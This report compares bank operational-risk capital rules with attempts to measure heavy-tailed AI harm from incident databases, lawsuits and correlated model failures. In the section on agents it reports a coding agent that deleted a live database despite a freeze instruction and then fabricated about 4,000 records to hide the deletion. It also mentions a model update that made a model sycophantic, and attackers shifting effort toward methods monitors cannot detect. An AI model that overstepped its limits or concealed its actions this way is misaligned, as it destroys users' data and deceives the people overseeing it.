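Under Basel II, a bank could, with its supervisor's approval, use its own model to set its capital for operational losses. The capital had to cover those losses in all but one year in a thousand (a one-year 99.9% value at risk). *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2016) describes the most common type of model, in which the bank fitted a frequency and a severity distribution to each relevant combination of business line and event type, then derived the distribution of the total loss for a year.

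The rules required at least five years of the bank's own data, or three when it first adopted a model. By Moscadelli's figures, a typical international bank had about 200 losses above €10,000 a year, so five years would give it about 1,000. When losses are heavy-tailed, a very bad year is usually the result of one very large loss. The 99.9% year therefore corresponds roughly to a single loss that only one in 200,000 exceeds. A sample of 1,000 is 200 times too small to be expected to contain even one such loss, so the bank had to extrapolate. Banks could add pooled data and expert scenarios, but each had its own problems.

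Cope, Mignola and colleagues examined whether the available data could support an estimate of the 99.9% quantile of losses in *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data* (2009). They found many of the problems "insurmountable" and proposed changes to the rules. When they removed the three largest losses from a sample, their estimate of that quantile fell by 65%.

Chen and Cosslett argue against leaving out the largest losses or giving them less weight, because these losses are real events that a bank's staff have already checked. They also point out that methods which reduce the weight of extreme losses require subjective choices, which a bank could exploit to hold less capital.

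In March 2016, the Basel Committee proposed dropping the internal models because banks had built them in such different ways that supervisors found it hard to compare the resulting capital figures. The Committee also had to replace its older, simpler formulas, which were based on income. Under those formulas, capital had stayed flat or fallen even as losses became larger and more frequent around the financial crisis. It chose a single new formula for all banks.

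### The formula that replaced the models

The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, in force in the international standards since January 2023, multiplies two numbers:

capital = business indicator component × internal loss multiplier

The business indicator measures the size of a bank's business from items in its accounts, such as interest, fees and trading results, averaged over three years. The component is 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. A bank with an indicator of €35 billion has a component of €5.37 billion.

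The multiplier adjusts this figure for the bank's own losses:

multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8)

LC, the loss component, is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the previous ten years, and BIC is the business indicator component. The multiplier is 1 when the two are equal, which for this bank means average losses of €358 million a year. A single loss of €3.58 billion would double that average, raising the multiplier to 1.24 and the bank's required capital by about €1.3 billion. A bank with no losses would still have a multiplier of 0.54. National supervisors can set the multiplier to 1 for every bank, in which case past losses have no effect on required capital.

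The new approach still relied on extrapolating to the tail, but regulators did it once for the whole industry instead of leaving it to each bank. According to Peters and colleagues, its predecessor came from the Committee's own loss model. The Committee fitted four severity distributions to data from many banks, estimated a 99.9% loss for each bank, and then looked for accounting figures that predicted those estimates.

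### The case for keeping the models

Peters and colleagues thought that regulators should have standardised the models instead of abolishing them. They simulated 1,000 years of losses at banks whose business and risks never changed, and found that the capital required under the 2016 draft of the formula could more than double from one year to the next.

The final formula is steadier than the draft. The draft counted each loss above €100 million at 19 times its contribution to the annual average and each loss below €10 million at 7 times, while the final version counts every loss at 15 times. For a bank with a multiplier of 1, required capital would double only if average losses rose almost ninefold. The drawback is that two banks of the same size with the same average losses now need the same capital, even if one had thousands of small errors and the other a single enormous fine.

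Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016), in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*, had already objected that the draft was not sensitive enough to risk. They calculated that the capital required of two banks of similar size with very different loss patterns could differ by at most 50% under the draft, but by a factor of more than 30 under a model. In their simulations, the draft formula's results also varied more than those of a simple model. All three worked at banks and had also written the 2009 paper that criticised the models.

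Mignola and colleagues' simulations favored the models by fitting lognormal distributions to losses drawn from lognormal distributions. A real bank does not know which type of distribution is right, and the lognormal example above shows how far off its estimate can be if it chooses the wrong one. A factor of 30 between two banks is an advantage only if the model ranks them correctly.

Chen and Cosslett tried to make the models less fragile by using a more flexible curve for the tail. For the heavy-tailed event types at the bank they studied, this gave capital about equal to the total recorded losses. They consider this more reasonable than the standard models' results. It is plausible, but it can't be checked, because nobody has observed the bank's true once-in-a-thousand-years loss.

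The strongest argument for the models may be the incentives they give banks. Under a model, a bank that improves its controls can hope to hold less capital, while the formula rewards better controls only slowly, as old losses drop out of the ten-year average. Peters and colleagues add that the formula discourages banks from reporting losses, since each reported loss can raise required capital for ten years, and that it ignores scenarios of losses that have not happened yet. A rule that tied an AI developer's duties to the number or cost of its reported incidents would also discourage it from reporting them.

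## Do recorded AI harms follow a heavy-tailed pattern?

Banks recorded what each loss cost them, whereas most records of AI harm come from news stories, which often describe the damage without putting a figure on it. These records can show how often AI goes wrong and in what ways, but they show little about how much of the total harm comes from extreme incidents rather than ordinary ones.

Lawsuits and fraud reports provide some monetary figures, which look skewed, but there are too few to show whether AI harm is heavy-tailed. One of the largest payouts also has little to do with how anyone used an AI system.

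### The main incident records

The AI Incident Database relies on reports that members of the public and experts submit voluntarily. Editors at the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the database, review the reports and file all those about one event under a single incident number. The numbering has reached 1,697. The reports describe harm in words, so readers usually can't compare the size of two incidents.

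The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* takes its incidents from that database and adds severity ratings. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the method. A language model first summarises the reports on an incident and identifies the harms. In a separate step, it rates the severity of ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy infringement and damage to infrastructure. The second step uses only structured information about the harms, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings.

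The OECD runs a larger monitor that uses software to group news articles about the same event. It lists about 16,400 incidents and hazards (events that could have led to harm). The entries vary widely, and some describe no specific, measurable loss. For example, OECD's *AI-Powered Editing Tools Drive Surge in Insurance Fraud in the US* (2026) covers a study by the data company Verisk, which found that 36% of American consumers were willing to alter images or documents for an insurance claim. Another entry covers a warning from economists and technology leaders about job losses.

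In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) screened the OECD entries for actual harm and merged them with the AI Incident Database and the similar AIAAIC collection. The merged dataset has 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, 6,129 of them from the OECD monitor.

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is much larger, with 54,386 incidents drawn from 264,776 reports. The team started from 683 million news records, mostly in English and Chinese. They used keywords to find articles about AI, a language model to pick out reports of specific harmful events, and a third program to group reports of the same event. RiskNet also gives each incident one of the EU AI Act's risk levels, but in tests this label matched the experts' choice only 54% of the time, and a risk level describes the type of system rather than the damage it did.

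These collections also differ in what they count as one event. Allmendinger and colleagues follow the AI Incident Database and count a whole episode, including later lawsuits and investigations, as one incident. A student posting fake nude images of a classmate counts as one incident, and so does a flawed system that affects thousands of people for years. This choice affects the tail, just as the choice of where a bank filed its Madoff loss did.

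### What the severity ratings can show

The MIT ratings run from 0 to 5, where 1 means negligible harm. For each kind of harm, an incident gets separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the model infers from the description. Of the 1,498 incidents in an export from June 2026, 1,166 (78%) have a rating of 1 for direct financial harm, and only 10 have a rating of 5.

The ratings are ordinal, meaning they rank incidents without fixing how far apart the levels are. The resemblance to the bank data, in which a few dozen losses accounted for a third of the money, may therefore not hold. If a rating of 5 means five times as much harm as a rating of 1, the ten worst incidents would account for 2% to 4% of all direct financial harm. If each step means ten times as much harm, they would account for at least 23% and possibly more than 95%, depending on how the other 322 incidents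 are rated.

An analyst can therefore use an ordinal scale to count the incidents above a given level or find the median rating, but not to add up harm, take an average or estimate a tail index. The scale also stops at 5, so a disaster far worse than anything on record would get the same rating as the ten incidents already rated 5. Ratings for different types of harm cannot be compared either, because Mylius does not claim that a 4 for privacy is as bad as a 4 for physical harm.

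Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, looked for a way to set priorities using only ordinal data. They adapted the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. For each kind of harm, they counted the incidents at each rating from 1 to 5, separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm, and measured how unevenly the incidents were spread over the five ratings:

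R = (1/150) × the sum of d(i, j) over all pairs of ratings i and j

Here d(i, j) is the Euclidean distance between the counts at ratings i and j, after each count is divided by the average for its type of harm (direct, indirect or inferred). The number 150 is 2 × 3 × 5², where 3 is the number of harm types and 5 is the number of ratings.

The next table compares this index with Giudici and colleagues' separate severity score for direct harm. The score is higher when more incidents have high ratings.

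| Kind of harm | Concentration index | Direct severity score |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 0.461 | 0.250 |
| Infrastructure | 0.459 | 0.251 |
| Property | 0.450 | 0.260 |
| Physical | 0.438 | 0.273 |
| Democracy | 0.420 | 0.274 |
| Financial | 0.391 | 0.306 |
| Differential treatment | 0.387 | 0.305 |
| Privacy | 0.378 | 0.311 |
| Civil rights | 0.370 | 0.316 |
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 0.359 |

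The five most concentrated harms are the five with the lowest severity scores. The two rankings are almost exact opposites because the index is high whenever incidents cluster at one rating, even if that rating is "negligible". If every incident were rated 1, that rating would hold five times the average count and the others would hold none. The distance between it and each of the other four would be √(5² + 5² + 5²), or 8.66. Each of these four pairs counts twice, so the sum would be 69.3 and the index would be 0.462.

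Environmental harm scores 0.461, which means that almost every incident has the same rating. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* reports only one incident rated above negligible for direct environmental damage. So environmental harm ranks first in the index because the database contains almost none of it.

Giudici and colleagues suggest that the most concentrated harms may deserve closer attention, but they say a high score doesn't by itself mean greater severity. Nor does it mean that a few incidents cause most of the harm, which is what concentration means for bank losses. Environmental harm could still be heavy-tailed, but one non-negligible case on record isn't enough to show it.

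### Errors in the ratings

Mylius estimated from spot checks in 2025 that about 20% of incidents may have a severity rating one or two points away from what a human would give, and a few were off by much more. The MIT team has not yet completed a systematic check of the ratings.

Errors of this size matter little for the typical incident but a lot for the tail. Only 10 of the 1,498 incidents have the top rating for direct financial harm, so a handful of mistakes could halve or double that number. The mistakes would probably not cancel out. If more incidents belong just below the top rating than in it, random errors will move more incidents into the top group than out of it.

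Severity ratings can also measure the wrong thing. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles from July 2014 to February 2025, of which 33 were rated negligible, 39 minor, 3 substantial and none severe. These ratings are weak evidence of a thin tail because they measure impact on national security. Abraham and colleagues point out that neither the fatal Tesla Autopilot crash of 2016 nor the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian counts as severe. One of the three substantial incidents is an allegation that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

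Abraham and colleagues gave the four classes weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50. With these weights, the three substantial incidents make up 17% of the total. If the two fatal crashes were moved to the severe class, they alone would make up about 36%. The weights are a judgment call, but the example shows how much the apparent shape of the tail can depend on how two of the 75 incidents are rated.

### The heavy tail in news coverage

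The number of news reports per incident in RiskNet is heavy-tailed. About 30% of incidents have only one report and the average is 4.9, but the most-reported incident has 151. Zhang and colleagues fitted a power law to the upper end of this distribution and got an exponent of about 2.53.

They do not specify which of two common definitions of the exponent they used. If 2.53 describes how fast the chance of exceeding a given size falls as size increases, it is the tail index α. If it describes how fast the probability of each exact size falls, α is one lower, or 1.53. Under a pure Pareto law, the top 1% of incidents would account for about 6% of all reports in the first case and 20% in the second.

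The method may also have cut off the top of the distribution. For each report, the software looked up the 150 most similar reports, once by comparing full texts and once by comparing summaries of the event. It grouped reports into one incident only if it classified every pair of them as a match. The largest incident has 151 reports, exactly one more than the lookup limit, so the software may have capped its size. The matching rule also tends to split incidents. In a test, it produced 476 incidents where the reference data had 351. The real distribution of coverage could therefore have a heavier tail than the fitted one.

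An analyst with a perfect measure of coverage would still need to know how coverage grows with harm to estimate the tail index of harm. If the number of reports were proportional to harm, both would have the same tail index. If it grew with the square root of harm, so that an event 100 times as bad got 10 times the coverage, the tail index of harm would be half that of coverage. That would be about 1.3 or 0.8, depending on which definition Zhang and colleagues used, and 0.8 implies an infinite mean. The real link is surely much looser, since a chatbot's bizarre answer can get more attention than a fatal warehouse accident.

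### What the press leaves out

Self-driving cars are a rare case where press coverage can be compared with complete records, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The database recorded 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded 0 to 22 collisions. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12). Allowing for a two-month delay in news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.20, which could still be due to chance.

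The two sources sometimes moved in opposite directions. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions fell to almost zero, but the number of incidents in the database rose because the story attracted so much coverage.

Crashes are among the easiest AI harms to notice because they leave damaged cars and police reports, while harms spread thinly across many people are harder to notice. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared welfare payments with averaged income data and automatically sent people demands for money they often didn't owe. A federal judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. That is roughly A$4,000 each, too little for any single demand to have made the news. The scheme used a simple formula instead of machine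 learning, but the MIT data also include incidents with algorithmic and automated systems, and a more sophisticated system could wrongly refuse benefits in the same way.

Companies' disclosures do little to fill this gap. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the risk warnings the companies involved published for US investors. The warnings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to elections or public information. For example, changes to Google's search algorithms in 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and Alphabet's filings before and after did not mention that type of risk. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of incidents.

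Extra coverage of striking events makes the tail look heavier than it is, but leaving out diffuse harm can make it look lighter. Robodebt would be among the costliest incidents ever recorded if a database counted it as one incident, as it would under the usual rule, so omitting similar schemes would remove some of the largest events. Nobody knows which effect is stronger.

### Where the money has gone

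Measuring harm in money would avoid the problems of ordinal ratings. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Deepfakes and copyright claims dominate this early record, while businesses that only use AI tools barely appear yet. *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) describes a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, with MIT and the insurance technology company Testudo, which concludes that these businesses bear most of the risk. Both findings can be true, because a business can be responsible for losses that have not happened yet.

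The most common categories of AI harm again seem to differ from the most costly ones. Scams and consumer fraud using synthetic media were the largest group of new entries in the AI Incident Database (2026) in spring 2026. Copyright claims made up only about 11% of the more than 700 American lawsuits over generative AI that Gallagher Re counted from 2020 to 2025, but they include the largest known settlement.

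In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had pirated to train its chatbot, S&P Global reports. According to EconoFact, this is the largest copyright settlement in history. Other cases involving large sums include a settlement that the Texas attorney general announced with Meta in 2024, a Florida jury's verdict against Tesla in 2025, and a fraud in Hong Kong in which an employee transferred about $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's finance chief.

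| Event | Amount | Cause of the loss | Did the harm come from deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's settlement with authors, 2025 | $1.5 billion | Pirated books in the training data | No |
| Meta's settlement with Texas, 2024 | $1.4 billion | Facial recognition on users' photos without consent | Yes |
| Verdict against Tesla, 2025 | $243 million | A fatal crash with Autopilot switched on | Yes |
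| Hong Kong deepfake fraud, 2024 | $25 million | Criminals who impersonated a finance chief | Yes, through misuse |

Anthropic's settlement with authors, about $3,000 for each of half a million books, is not evidence about the risks of using AI, because the company would have owed them money even if it had never released a model. Regulators should exclude it when they measure harm from deployed systems, but insurers that cover AI companies should count it.

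The other payouts aren't pure measures of harm either, because they also reflect enforcement, as misconduct losses at banks do. Meta's payment reflects a strict Texas privacy law as well as any damage to users, and the jury in the Tesla case awarded $200 million of the total as punitive damages. The Hong Kong loss is the closest to a direct measure of harm, but no AI company paid it. The four sums also can't show how smaller losses are distributed, since they are on the list only because they are large.

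Fraud may have a lighter tail than these cases suggest, at least so far. *The Deepfake Coverage Cliff* (2026), an insurance blog post, cites the FBI's annual report on internet crime. Victims reported $20.9 billion in losses for 2025, and the FBI linked $893 million of this to AI scams. A fraud as large as the one in Hong Kong would make up less than 3% of the AI total, so that total probably consists of many smaller losses. However, the FBI counts only reported losses, and many victims may not realise that the voice on the phone was AI-generated.

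The median payment in settled AI lawsuits was $4 million, according to Testudo figures in Reuters' *Growing AI liability risks outpace policyholders ability to address them* (2025). The Anthropic settlement is 375 times as large. If there had been 200 settled cases, a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 0.8 would typically produce a gap of about that size, but so would a lognormal distribution with a large spread. The median and the largest payment are not enough to tell the two apart.

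Many claims are also still in progress. Trout and colleagues expect larger losses from 2026 on, because people have filed a growing number of lawsuits over deaths and over AI systems that gave legal advice without a licence. Payouts may take years, as they can after misconduct at banks, and cases that settle privately may never enter the record.

### Is there a tail index for AI harm?

None of these studies fits a tail index to AI harm. The only power law among them, from RiskNet, describes news coverage. Researchers who need a distribution of losses have to take one from another field. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which proposes a way to price insurance for AI agents, takes its severity scale from cyber and software losses and doesn't estimate how often real agents cause claims. This is a sensible starting point, but some estimates of α for cyber losses are as low as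 0.6 to 0.7, which means a very heavy tail. A model that uses such a tail is heavy-tailed by assumption, so its results cannot be used as evidence that AI harm is heavy-tailed.

Only ten incidents have the top rating for financial harm, too few to estimate α precisely. Even if a researcher found the exact cost of each one and the Hill estimate of α came out at 1.2, the 95% interval would run from about 0.5 to 1.9. An α of 0.5 implies an infinite mean, while an α of 1.9 implies a fairly moderate tail in which the largest 1% of losses account for about 11% of the total.

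With an estimated tail index of 1.2, ruling out an infinite mean takes about 140 large losses. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents of all kinds from May to July 2026. If the same proportion of them had the top financial rating as before, that would be about four a year, and collecting 140 would take more than 30 years. It would take less time if the number of incidents kept growing, if a lower threshold proved good enough, or if companies had to report their losses, as banks do.

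## Why might AI make very large or simultaneous losses more likely?

The record of AI losses is too short to estimate how heavy their tail is. Another approach is to examine which kinds of AI failure could cause losses far larger than usual. The simplest case is accumulation, in which many losses occur together because they share a cause.

### A thousand companies and one model

Suppose 1,000 companies use an AI system, and each has a 1% chance a year of a failure that costs it $1 million. If the failures are independent, about 10 companies have one in a given year, give or take 3. If every failure instead comes from a fault in a model they all share, the companies together lose $1 billion in one year out of 100 and nothing in the other 99. The table adds a case in between, where a tenth of each company's risk comes from the shared model.

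| Source of the failures | Typical year | Expected annual loss | Average loss in the worst 1% of years | Chance of a $1 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | $10 million | $10 million | $19 million | Practically zero |
| One in ten from the shared model | $9 million | $10 million | About $120 million | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| All from the shared model | Nothing | $10 million | $1 billion | 1 in 100 a year |

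The expected loss and each company's own risk are the same in every row, so a regulator who assessed the companies one at a time could not tell the three cases apart.

Adding more companies doesn't remove the risk they share. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, give a formula for the risk that remains. Their numbers are illustrative. In the middle row, expected shortfall at the 99% level can't fall below $109,000 per company, however many companies join. If all failures were independent, it would fall towards $10,000.

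### The CrowdStrike outage

Ordinary software has already caused simultaneous losses. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration update to computers running its Windows software. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), but The Stack reported that more than 8.5 million machines had been affected by then. About 99% of the company's Windows sensors were back online ten days later, according to its *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

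Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the outage's direct losses to Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. The outage hit 125 of them, at an average cost of more than $40 million each. Parametrix sells outage insurance, so it benefits if companies worry about outages. Its figure leaves out smaller firms and other countries. Trout and colleagues put total American losses in the tens of billions. CIO Dive reported another firm's estimate that insurers would pay $400 million to $1.5 billion, possibly the largest single loss in two decades of cyber insurance.

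The damage depended heavily on what the computers were used for. Six airlines together lost about $860 million, while 130 manufacturers lost $36 million. Knowing how companies use a system therefore helps predict the size of a shared loss, even though that use doesn't cause the failure.

The fault was in a configuration file, not an AI model, so the outage isn't evidence of how often AI will fail. But it does show that one supplier's mistake can cost billions within hours.

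### Do different models fail together?

Trout and colleagues report that three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. A change at one of them can reach many users quickly. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model had become too flattering and sometimes reinforced users' delusions.

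Simultaneous losses are a problem for insurers, who rely on most customers not claiming at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions and found no public product that covers the combined losses when one model provider's failure affects many customers. Insurers can price hurricane cover partly because wind speed is a rough guide to damage, but there is no equivalent scale for a faulty model.

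Using several providers helps less if their models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found a similar pattern in trading decisions. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios, then removed the part of each model's decisions that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remainders were more alike among more capable models. The variance of the remainder was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models could not reduce it below about 0.010. By their formula,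 averaging two models would reduce it to about 0.016 and averaging eight to about 0.011, so most of the possible reduction comes from the first few models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from the same provider are especially alike, but Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of sharing a provider. They had only 21 pairs to compare, from seven models, so they could easily have missed an effect.

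Similar behaviour does not always increase risk. In Ross and colleagues' simulated markets, prices stayed closer to true value as AI traders replaced traders who acted at random. This effect reversed when every AI trader received the same false commentary, which put the true value 25–30% too low. In markets with only AI traders, pricing errors were five to seven times the baseline. This was a severe test, because all eight pieces of commentary agreed and included instructions to act on the false estimate. Each market also contained only one family of models, so the experiment does not show whether a mixture would do better.

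### One error repeated many times

A single deployer can also cause a very large loss if its system repeats a small mistake. An official who misreads a rule gets only their own cases wrong, but a program applies the same misreading to every case it handles, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did when it calculated welfare debts from averaged incomes.

The total harm from a mistake depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a program overcharges 100,000 people a day by $10 each. If someone notices after a day, the harm is $1 million. If no one notices for 566 days, the average time banks took to discover misconduct, the harm is $566 million.

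Growth in use can turn this into a heavy tail. Suppose use of the program doubles every year and the chance of someone discovering the mistake stays constant. After 566 days on average, each extra year leaves about half of the mistakes still undiscovered but doubles the harm that each one does. The tail index is:

α = 1/(g × D)

Here g is the growth rate of use (0.69 a year if use doubles annually) and D is the average time to discovery in years. If discovery takes 566 days on average, α is about 0.9, which implies an infinite mean. If it takes six months, α is 2.9, and if it takes one month, α is about 17. The formula exaggerates the tail, because use can't double forever and larger harms are usually easier to notice. But it suggests that finding mistakes quickly can matter as much as making fewer of them.

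When many organizations use the same AI system, its errors can also fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is one in 10 billion. If they all use the same program and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is 10%. The average number of wrong rejections is the same in both cases, but with the shared program, all ten employers reject the same people.

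*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal version of this worry to a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan, which showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker yet leave society worse off. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) argues that similar biases in language models lead to unequal rates of exclusion in hiring. However, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and the same Raghavan doubt that using one algorithm everywhere makes exclusion more likely. In the example above, the ten human recruiters may also share prejudices, so their errors need not be independent.

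### Agents that act without review

An AI agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it acts on its mistakes. Trout and colleagues describe a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database despite an instruction to freeze all changes, then invented about 4,000 records to hide the deletion. They also report that the length of tasks agents can finish without help doubles roughly every four months, which gives agents more time to act before anyone checks the result.

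Monitoring is less useful when an action takes effect at once and nobody can reverse it. Nagaraj and Lee model such actions as random events that happen at a rate Λ. The chance of at least one in T years is:

1 − e^(−ΛT)

If an agent takes a disastrous action once a century on average, the chance that it takes one within ten years is about 9.5%. Closer monitoring doesn't change this chance, because the monitor detects the action only after it has happened.

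This result assumes that the action takes no time and that monitoring doesn't make the agent less likely to attempt it. Many real actions do take time. A bank transfer, for example, can take hours to settle, which gives a person time to stop it. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend building in delays and confirmation steps, or removing the dangerous action altogether. Trading firms, for instance, set a hard limit on order size in the software that sends orders, so an agent can't exceed it.

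Agents can also trigger reactions in one another, as trading programs have in sudden market crashes. Trout and colleagues say that odd behaviour among groups of agents has so far been short-lived and has not caused a catastrophic loss.

### Attackers who choose the target

An attacker can choose the target where an attack would do the most damage, whereas accidents happen wherever the fault is. Nagaraj and Lee compare attacking one company with attacking a model that many agents share. The gain from attacking the company is fixed, while the gain from attacking the model grows with the number of agents, so above some number the model is the better target.

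Some attackers would target a shared AI model instead of a single company even if few agents used the model, while others would do so only if thousands did. Suppose attacking the model costs $20 million more and does $1 million of harm for each agent that uses it, while attacking the company does $5 million of harm in total. A criminal who gains one cent per dollar of harm, and expects a punishment equivalent to losing $30 million for attacking the model, would choose the model only if more than about 5,000 agents used it. An attacker who values each dollar of harm at a dollar and doesn't fear punishment would choose it if more than 25 agents used it.

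Their tail-dominance theorem shows how this difference affects the worst losses. It assumes that ordinary attackers never cause more than a set amount of harm, while a destructive attacker strikes the shared model with a fixed probability and always causes a larger loss. Suppose the probability is 1% a year, the destructive attack costs $1 billion, and ordinary attacks cost at most $50 million a year. The expected shortfall at the 99% level is then exactly $1 billion, whether ordinary attacks cost $1 million or $40 million in a typical year. At the 95% level it is between $200 million and $240 million, because destructive attacks account for only a fifth of the worst 5% of years.

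Even a large number of past incidents can therefore be a poor guide to future losses. There is a 90% chance that ten years of records would contain thousands of ordinary attacks and no destructive one. An analyst who fitted a tail to those records would be using thefts to estimate losses from sabotage, and more data on thefts would make the estimate look more precise without correcting it.

The theorem's conclusion follows almost immediately from its assumptions, so it depends on whether they hold. Ordinary criminals can cause more harm than they intend, for example when malicious software spreads beyond its target, so there may be no ceiling on the losses they cause. The probability of a destructive attack is also unknown. Nagaraj and Lee say that the bias in past records comes from attackers' incentives and not from small samples. This goes further than the theorem, because a thousand years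 of records would contain about ten destructive attacks if the probability stayed at 1% a year, although nobody can wait that long in practice.

### Sudden changes past a threshold

Heavy tails could also arise if an AI system behaved safely up to some point and then changed abruptly. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models this with a single quantity that varies at random, such as computing power or the intensity of attacks on the system. In the model, the loss is zero unless that quantity exceeds a threshold, at which point the system jumps to a new state and the loss can be very large.

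The jump alone is not enough to make losses heavy-tailed, because the tail also depends on how the loss grows after the jump. In one version of the model, the loss grows with the distance past the threshold, raised to a power k. If that distance has a tail index of a, the loss has a tail index of a/k. If a is 3, a loss that grows with the cube of the distance has a tail index of 1, and so an infinite mean. A loss that grows with the square root has a tail index of 6, which is a thinner tail than the distance itself has.

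Perrier also considers a version in which the loss is largest just past the threshold. This gives a Pareto tail for almost any distribution of the random quantity, but it requires a system that barely crosses the threshold to do more harm than one that goes far beyond it. It is hard to see why AI would behave like that.

The paper is pure theory and uses no loss data. It doesn't identify the quantity a regulator should measure or the threshold for that quantity. Its practical suggestion, to find such quantities and keep them well below their thresholds, would be useful only once someone had identified both.

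### Are the largest losses already growing?

Trout and colleagues interpret their two trends, fewer incidents per use but larger worst losses, as signs that the tail is getting thicker. Many of them work in insurance, and the case for new AI insurance is stronger if large losses are becoming more likely.

Each use of AI can become safer while the harm from a single fault grows. From 2023 to 2025, incidents rose fourfold while use grew about twentyfold, so incidents per use fell. Better reliability reduces the number of separate failures, but a fault in a shared model affects everyone who uses it. If the harm from such a fault is proportional to use, it would have been about 20 times as large in 2025 as in 2023.

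Trout and colleagues expect greater capabilities to add to this risk, because agents that can do more valuable work can also do more damage. They note that a new model can raise the risk without any fault, for example if it is much better at finding security flaws.

### What could thin the tail?

Companies can make shared failures rarer or smaller. The next table shows the effect of two common safeguards when one model causes every failure.

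| Safeguard | Chance of a $1 billion loss in a year | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | $10 million |
| Release to 10 companies first, which catches 90% of faults | 1 in 1,000 | $1.1 million |
| Four models with independent faults | 1 in 100 million | $10 million |
| Four models with one fault in ten in common | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million |

Releasing an update in stages reduces both the expected loss and the chance of disaster. Before the outage, CrowdStrike did this for new versions of its software but sent smaller configuration updates to everyone at once. It then promised to stage those too, and its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reports that the extra release stages were in place by August. Staging works best for faults that show up quickly, such as crashes, so a model that gives slightly bad financial advice could pass through every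 stage.

Using several suppliers makes a total failure much less likely, but it doesn't reduce the expected loss. With four independent models, the chance of losing at least $250 million is about 1 in 25 a year. The last row of the table shows how much of the benefit disappears if the models share even a tenth of their faults.

Trout and colleagues say that most developers of AI applications keep a backup model from another provider ready, and Leung and colleagues consider such diversification practical now, provided the backup can handle the work. A backup is most useful in an outage, when everyone can see that the main model has stopped, and does little when the main model keeps running but gives wrong answers.

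Providers can also fix faults quickly because they run most models on their own servers. Parametrix found that cloud systems recovered quickly from the CrowdStrike outage, while companies relying on physical computers took longer. Trout and colleagues add that developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to harm many victims. However, withdrawing a faulty model does not reverse payments that its agents have already made. Researchers have shown that attacks on many AI systems at once are possible, but no such attack has yet caused a major loss.

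Human checks can stop a bad action before it takes effect, but better detection can also push deliberate attackers towards methods that are harder to stop. Nagaraj and Lee model an attacker who divides a fixed amount of effort between methods the defender can detect and methods it can't. In one version of their model, where the two start out equally rewarding, halving the reward from detectable methods raises the share of effort on undetectable ones from 50% to 80%. Harm from undetectable attacks rises by about 26%, but total harm still falls by about 21%.

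## How do AI laws sort systems into risk tiers?

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by use, although a shared model, a repeated error or a deliberate attack can cause very large losses in almost any field. It has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. Some American state laws instead classify models by how much computing power went into them, regardless of use.

### The EU's tiers

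*AI Act*, an overview by the European Commission, describes four levels of risk. The table splits the high-risk level in two because a system can qualify by two routes, and the rules for each take effect on different dates.

| Tier | What puts a system there | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited (Article 5) | One of nine harmful practices, such as social scoring | A ban | February 2025; December 2026 for the ninth |
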